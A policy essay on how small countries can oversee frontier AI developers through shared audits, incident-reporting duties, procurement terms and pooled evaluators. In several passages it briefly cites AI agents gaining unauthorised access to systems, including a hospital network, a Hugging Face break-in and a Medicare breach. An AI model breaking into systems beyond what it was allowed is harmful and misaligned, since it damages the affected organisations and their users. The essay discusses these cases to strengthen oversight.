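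Mutual recognition would address the first objection better than a new UN agency would. American auditors would examine American companies, and foreign governments would agree to accept the results. The United States already enforces international standards when it chooses to, as the FAA does with foreign airlines. Concern about Chinese influence is a reason for the United States to help write the standards, since other countries will write them anyway. For now, mutual recognition would do little to help American developers sell abroad, because few countries demand their own audits and the companies can sell almost everywhere without an agreement.

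China's government objects to rules written by a group of American allies. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and technological barriers that disrupt the supply chain. In 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its objection is fair in the case of the evaluation network, which includes the United States and several of its allies but not China.

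China accepts international minimum standards in aviation, where it helps set them, so the objection is partly about who sets the standards. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, which would guarantee China a seat.

Chips are a more serious obstacle. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as the main reward for joining. Trager and colleagues, however, say that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving them, because export controls also serve other purposes. China could then meet every safety standard and still not get the chips. To bring China in, an agreement would have to promise it something more definite or leave chips out.

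Developing countries fear that others will write the rules without them and then use those rules to exclude them. The history of Basel supports this fear, since most of the countries that adopted its first agreement had no vote on it. Developing countries may also be unable to afford a regulator that could pass an international audit. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of any country that asks, and leave penalties to that country's government. This would cost the country less than building its own agency, but it would depend on foreign experts.

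They also want a share of the benefits. The President of Finland and the other leaders behind the Call for Control said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI. The NYU Center's framework would link governance to equitable access, and Belfield would give the new agency a duty, like the IAEA's, to spread the technology as well as control it. None of these proposals includes funding. Kenya or Bangladesh could reasonably ask for a firm commitment of computing power or training before agreeing to turn away uncertified models.

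Poorer and smaller countries do not necessarily want fewer rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at the summit that AI will keep concentrating power unless governments are prepared to pass laws to stop it. dpa-AFX quotes her as warning that "the horse has already bolted from the stables".

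## What a small country can do

Norway, Finland, New Zealand and Singapore each have five to just over six million people, and none has a frontier developer. Such a country cannot subpoena OpenAI in San Francisco, and a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would barely notice the loss of its market. It can still protect itself to some extent if it relies on checks made elsewhere and asks developers mainly for things they can easily provide.

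### Why a developer can leave

Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in a small country. If the country demands its own $5 million audit every year, the developer loses $2 million by staying, so it leaves. If the country instead accepts a foreign audit and charges the developer $200,000 to review it, the developer keeps $2.8 million and stays.

The small country has this problem because an audit costs about the same however many people it protects. The developer in the example earns $0.60 per resident, so a country would need more than 8.3 million people for the developer to make money after paying for a separate $5 million audit. In a country of 50 million, the developer would earn $30 million before paying for the audit, and would probably object to it but still pay.

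The small country could pay for the audit itself for $1 per resident. But auditing five developers would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times what the American government's institute reportedly spends on all its work. Sharing an audit with other countries would be cheaper. If five countries of this size jointly required one audit, the developer would spend $5 million on it and earn $15 million from those countries.

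Some developers withhold models from rich markets. The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer ChatGPT or Claude in Hong Kong, and that Goldman Sachs cut off its staff there from Anthropic's models in April. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks, which probably have more to do with Hong Kong's position within China than with the cost of audits, so the case doesn't show that an audit rule would drive developers away. Losing access could still hurt a country's firms. One trader at a global bank in Hong Kong worries that competitors who can still use Claude will pull ahead of his team.

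A country that drives AI developers away could lose the benefits of their models and still face much of the risk. An AI agent can break into a hospital's network in a country where its developer has no customers, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

### Which models, and whose rules

The first step is to choose which models the law covers. A small authority has no good way to estimate training compute, so it could rely on other governments' classifications and cover any developer that has systemic-risk duties in the EU or counts as a large frontier developer in California. A minister should be able to add other developers by name, in case a capable model becomes popular locally before a larger regulator acts. The law should also define the developers it covers, not only the models, because a law limited to models on sale would miss internal research models like the one behind most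 of the Hugging Face break-in.

The second step is to decide what these developers must do. A small country can use incorporation by reference, in which its law names an outside document and gives it legal force. For example, according to TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* (2025), an industry group's response to the public consultation on Norway's draft AI law, the ministry proposed that the EU's AI Act should apply as Norwegian law. Norway would not have to write its own version of a very long regulation. A country outside Europe could refer to the safety chapter of the EU's Code in the same way, or to an ISO standard once a suitable one exists. The Code has the advantage of being free, whereas ISO sells most of its standards.

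The law also has to specify what happens when the outside document changes. Under a fixed reference, only the version that parliament approved applies, while an automatic reference brings in later versions as soon as they appear.

A fixed reference keeps parliament in control but can go out of date quickly. Norway's ministry sent its draft law out for consultation on 30 June 2025 and planned to have it in force by late summer 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that the government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, at least 20 months after the consultation began. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a compute threshold fixed in the first draft would by then be five to six times too high.

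An automatic reference avoids this delay, but it lets a foreign body change the country's law without consulting anyone there, which some constitutions may not allow. The country would also adopt any weakening of the Code along with the improvements.

A sensible compromise is for later versions to apply after six months unless the minister objects. But changes that bring in new companies or raise penalties should need an active decision. The Norwegian draft would give the government open powers to add detail by regulation, which would be quicker than passing a new statute. Norway's labour and welfare directorate (Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet, 2025) supported these powers because the government could fill in the details as it gained experience with the EU rules.

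### An authority the country can afford

The third step is to name an authority with the power to request documents, keep them secret and impose penalties. In its response to the Norwegian draft, the consumer council Forbrukerrådet (2025) asked the ministry to name the supervisors quickly and insisted that the market supervisor be independent. Independence is harder to secure in a small country, where the ministry that supervises AI companies may also be trying to attract them.

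Singapore divides the work between a government agency and a university. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* explains that the Infocomm Media Development Authority handles policy and foreign partnerships, while the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University works with it on the technical side. This suits a small country because a university may already employ people who can test models, so the government does not have to compete with AI companies to hire all of them.

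The centre received S$50 million over five years, or about US$8 million a year, according to The Edge Singapore. The grant also covers research on data sharing and other "trust technologies", so less than that goes to AI safety. Britain spends about $80 million a year on its institute, according to the Associated Press, or a little under $1.20 per resident. At that rate, a country of five million would spend about $6 million a year, enough for 30 people if each costs $200,000 including equipment and overheads.

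Thirty people could read audits, question developers and handle incidents, but they could not independently test every new frontier model. The British institute has more than three times as many technical staff for that job.

### Foreign audits and incident reports

The fourth step is to decide which foreign audits count. The law could require that the auditor has no financial stake in the developer, that the audit reaches at least the second assurance level (AAL-2), and that it covers the version of the model on sale in the country. It should also require the developer to show the authority's reviewers the full report, because they cannot judge the auditor's work from a public summary.

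Few audits, if any, would meet these conditions today, and the yearly audits Illinois will require do not start until 2028. In the meantime, the authority could ask developers that signed the Code for a copy of the Model Report they file with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office cannot pass the report on, but a developer can send it to another government under a confidentiality agreement with almost no effort.

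The fifth step is to require notice of incidents. The government caused some of the delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI's warning arrived in an inbox for tips from the public. A small country should therefore publish a contact that someone monitors day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes five people working 35 hours each, though an existing cybersecurity centre may already have them.

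The duty should apply whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to a system in the country, even during a test and even if nobody is hurt. A deadline of 72 hours would match New York's. The country can enforce the duty only against developers with customers, staff or assets there. It needs a promise from other developers, ideally in writing and with a deadline. When Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October, its head of policy for the region said the company was committed to sharing information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). That wording lets Anthropic decide how soon to share the information.

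Few countries, including larger ones, have this in place. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A small country could get ahead of most of them by adding one clause to a law and setting up a well-staffed desk.

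### What the government buys

The sixth step is for the government to use its position as a customer. More than 1,500 officers at Singapore's government technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build and maintain public services. A customer like this can ask the developer for a copy of the latest audit, notice of serious incidents, and a warning before it weakens a safeguard. The government can put these terms in a contract without passing a new law.

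Purchasing conditions are also less likely to drive a developer out. Suppose $1 million of the developer's $3 million comes from public bodies, and the contract terms cost $0.2 million to meet. The developer is then better off accepting them. Even if it refuses, the government loses a supplier but private users can keep using the model.

Regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies could require similar terms from the businesses they supervise. This would protect more important services, since an attack on the power grid would do more damage than one on a ministry's website. It would also put more of the developer's sales at stake, which strengthens the country's position if the terms are easy to meet but renews the risk that the developer will leave if they are burdensome. The regulators should therefore start with incident notice and copies of existing documents. They should also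 make sure that no essential service depends on a single model, because enforcing the terms could otherwise be too disruptive.

### Sharing the people who test

The seventh step is to share evaluation staff. Singapore has concentrated on multilingual testing and agent testing, and works on both with larger partners. It translated safety tests with Japan, worked with Canada to study whether AI judges score consistently across languages, and worked with South Korea to examine whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Its testing tool, Moonshot, is open source, so other small countries can use it without paying to develop their own. Singapore also runs workshops and red-teaming exercises for its neighbours in Southeast Asia.

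A small country could usefully specialise in testing whether models' safeguards work in its languages. A developer in California may have few staff who can judge this in Finnish or Māori, and automated judges are not a reliable substitute. The country's speakers can supply evidence that the developer would struggle to collect.

Australia, with about five times the population of Norway, also shares the work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an agreement between the Australian and Canadian institutes to exchange information on evaluations and do joint research on reducing risks. Australia planned to set up its institute in the first half of 2026. But the institute was among the last to hear about the Medicare breach. A country with capable evaluators therefore still needs a separate way to learn about incidents.

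If six small countries each contributed ten evaluators, they would have a team of 60. They would need common rules on secrecy and security clearance, because a leak in one country could make developers refuse access to all six. They would also have to agree in advance whose models to test first.

The seven steps would fit within the $6 million budget if the country spread its 30 people roughly as follows. The allocation is illustrative.

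| Step | What the law must do | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the models | Define covered developers; let a minister add others | 1 | $0.2m |
| Refer to outside rules | Name the document; say how later versions take effect | 2 | $0.4m |
| Name an authority | Give it powers to demand documents and impose penalties | 8 | $1.6m |
| Accept foreign audits | Set conditions; allow quick suspension | 5 | $1.0m |
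| Require incident notice | Set the trigger, deadline and contact | 5 | $1.0m |
| Use purchasing and infrastructure rules | Allow sector regulators to set terms; contracts need no new law | 2 | $0.4m |
| Share evaluators | Approve secondments and exchange of secrets | 7 | $1.4m |

The $1 million for audits covers reviews of five developers at $0.2 million each. If the developers pay these fees, as in the first example, the cost to taxpayers falls to $5 million.

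A country that cannot do all of this should begin with incident notification and the terms of its purchasing contracts. Both require little technical expertise and would be useful even if governments never agreed on a common standard.

### Gaining influence abroad

Small countries have more weight in some international bodies than the size of their markets would suggest. In SC 42, a participating country of five million people has one vote, the same as the United States. Because abstentions are common, a small group of countries voting together could block a draft standard.

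A small country usually achieves more by drafting standards than by blocking them, because whoever writes the first version decides much of what everyone else will discuss. The two officials who keep the country's legal references up to date could also sit on the committees that write the standards. They would need to stay in the job for several years, since newcomers take a long time to learn the process. A country with no frontier developer may also be more acceptable as a committee chair, because it has no national company to favour.

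Early members can help shape how an organisation works. Singapore and Kenya both belong to the ten-member evaluation network. Kenya has a much larger population than the small countries but, like them, has no frontier developer. It has written tasks for the network but apparently has never run a model in the joint exercises, so it can help decide what to test but depends on others to run the tests. A country joining now could ask to run part of each exercise on its own computers, with a visiting evaluator from a larger institute, so that its staff learn to run the tests themselves.

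Hosting a summit gives a small country influence over who attends and what they discuss. Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, hosted the November summit where the UN secretary-general and President Macron put forward proposals on AI.

Singapore is a relatively rare place where both American and Chinese companies do business. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices there in 2026, almost half of them American and a smaller number Chinese. In September one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, argued at a forum on relations with China that countries can regulate AI differently and still agree on a few practical matters. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) lists these as how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should start, and how to share information about incidents. They are modest enough that Washington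 and Beijing might both accept them, and they are a good opening position for any small country.

Staying neutral takes effort. The United States suspects smugglers of moving advanced Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia, and Singapore has said it will facilitate American checks. Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the developers it works with, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. Another government relying on the results of Singapore's evaluators would want to know about the investment and how the evaluators are protected from pressure, though the investment does not mean they would be lenient with Claude.

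### What the Call for Control changed

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control in September 2026. On the day of the launch, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digital minister, what an appeal like this changes. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, report that he did not claim any particular effect, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries carry out the leading research.

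The charge of symbolism is partly fair. Norway asked companies to accept mandatory testing before it had an AI law of its own. The companies had also moved on independent evaluation before the leaders did. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that the Call followed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

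Finland and Norway may deserve some credit for bringing governments together. Seven weeks after their September statement, the Paris Call's first list of signatories included six states. Five of them (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the statement, and the sixth was France. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call, so a group that began with only governments was now making joint commitments with two of the leading developers. The overlap doesn't show that the September statement led these countries to sign, since they might have joined a French initiative anyway. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the UN secretary-general welcomed the statement on the day it appeared, but his support didn't commit anyone to anything.

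The Call would carry more weight if its signatories did at home what they asked of others. Each could set a deadline for reporting incidents and name a contact without waiting for a new international institution. If all 20 countries used the same form, a developer could send one report to all of them.

### Waiting for others to regulate

New Zealand has come close to choosing the opposite approach. ACT party leader David Seymour said it was unrealistic to think the country could influence how the industry is regulated. According to the Otago Daily Times article *AI enters election campaign arena*, he thought New Zealand's best option was to be a "fast follower" of debates overseas. But he agreed that someone in government should be in charge of AI policy.

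*Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that New Zealand's opposition Labour Party wanted closer alignment with Australian standards and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, using existing resources. Academics quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, also called for a national office or institute. They doubted that countries could agree on a global pact to slow AI and thought New Zealand should focus on oversight at home and a stronger voice abroad.

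New Zealand's governing parties finished one seat short of a majority in the election on 7 November, and the final count on 27 November left them needing the support of a fourth party. Until they form a new government, the old one continues as a caretaker and cannot make significant decisions except in an emergency (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026).

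Seymour's argument is reasonable when applied to the models themselves. If the EU makes a developer fix a dangerous model before release, New Zealanders who use the same model benefit without paying for the work. A separate New Zealand threshold would add little, and the market-exit example shows that enforcing it with a separate audit could be expensive.

Following Europe is a poor way to get information, because New Zealand could miss warnings while it waits to copy the rules. Developers send their Model Reports and European incident reports to the AI Office, which has no general duty to warn New Zealand. The AI Act might not even cover an agent that broke into a New Zealand ministry, for the same reason that it probably doesn't cover the Medicare breach.

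Some Europeans may resent paying for checks that others use for free. A small country can answer this by contributing evaluators or language tests, which would also give it a better claim to see the results.

### Rules written by someone else

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to a few countries outside the Union. It adopts many EU laws but has no vote when the EU passes them. Estonia, with about a quarter of Norway's population, has a vote because it is an EU member, and the AI Act applies there directly, without an EEA decision. Estonia's vote carries little weight by itself, but its ministers, unlike Norway's, take part when governments negotiate changes.

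Norway also gets the rules late. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the EU's changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and that Norway opened its consultation on them on 30 October. The EU and the EEA countries must still agree to add the Act to the EEA agreement. According to a Norwegian ministry note reproduced by europalov.no, this requires a reservation under Article 103, which means the decision does not bind Norway until Norway has met its constitutional requirements, normally through a vote in parliament.

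Until then the Act's duties do not apply in Norway, so Norwegians lack its protection at home, but Norwegian companies must follow the Act when people use their AI systems in the EU. Existing laws on privacy, crime and copyright still apply.

A country outside the EEA has more freedom because it can refer to the Code, leave out the parts it dislikes and drop the reference later. However, the AI Office has no obligation to advise it or share the evidence with it. A country of five million is probably still better off with a good rule it had no vote on than with no rule, provided its law lets it reject a later version that makes things worse.

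### Pooling development as well as testing

Some researchers want countries without a frontier developer to build one together. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian research groups published a blueprint for "mid-sized economies" to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. They warned that countries without their own models or the hardware to train them face a choice "between dependence and weakness" (quoted in Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025).

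Canada and Norway took a small step in this direction in February, when their ministers met in India and agreed to explore expanding access to computing power, working together on frontier models designed for safety, and bringing Norway into the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a group meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Government of Norway's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* contains no funding commitments or dates.

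Training a frontier model costs far more than testing one. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion, or about $190 per resident in a country of five million. Ten such countries could split that cost for about $19 per resident, but they would still need a data centre, electricity and engineers, and they would have to buy new chips to keep up with leading developers, which already use far more than 32,000.

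A shared model could give its owners first-hand knowledge of how developers work, and some protection if an American company withdrew. But it would also add a competitor to the race, and the owners would need someone independent to audit them. The same $1 billion would fund the $6 million-a-year programme for more than 150 years. Mid-sized economies such as Canada may have good economic reasons to build a model, but for a small country whose main concern is safety, shared evaluation is much better value.

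### Whether small countries have changed anyone's conduct

None of these cases shows that a small country's rule led a frontier developer to change a safeguard, or the United States or China to change a policy. The idea has hardly been tested, because Norway's law is not in force, New Zealand has not written one, and Singapore has mostly worked through voluntary agreements.

Singapore has come closest to influencing a developer directly. Anthropic agreed in October to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's government on evaluating models. Microsoft had signed a similar agreement in June to exchange best practices on testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). OpenAI mentioned Singapore's institute in an article on building safety standards, which the country's digital minister called "encouraging". These developments show that developers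 take Singapore's evaluators seriously, but not that any developer has changed a model or delayed a release because of the evaluators' findings.

Singapore also had unusual advantages. It ranks second among 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population, and its sovereign wealth fund is one of Anthropic's major backers, but Anthropic says Singapore gets no priority access to its unreleased models. A country with less money and fewer users is unlikely to negotiate better access alone, so a joint request with other small countries is more promising.

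Norway could provide a better test if its law takes effect. Developers might delay new models there, as the exit argument implies, or simply extend to Norway what they already do for the EU. Extending seems more likely, because the Norwegian rules would add little to their work, but it would mainly be evidence of the EU's influence. Norway's own influence would be easier to see if it added a duty to report incidents directly to Norwegian authorities and developers began to comply.
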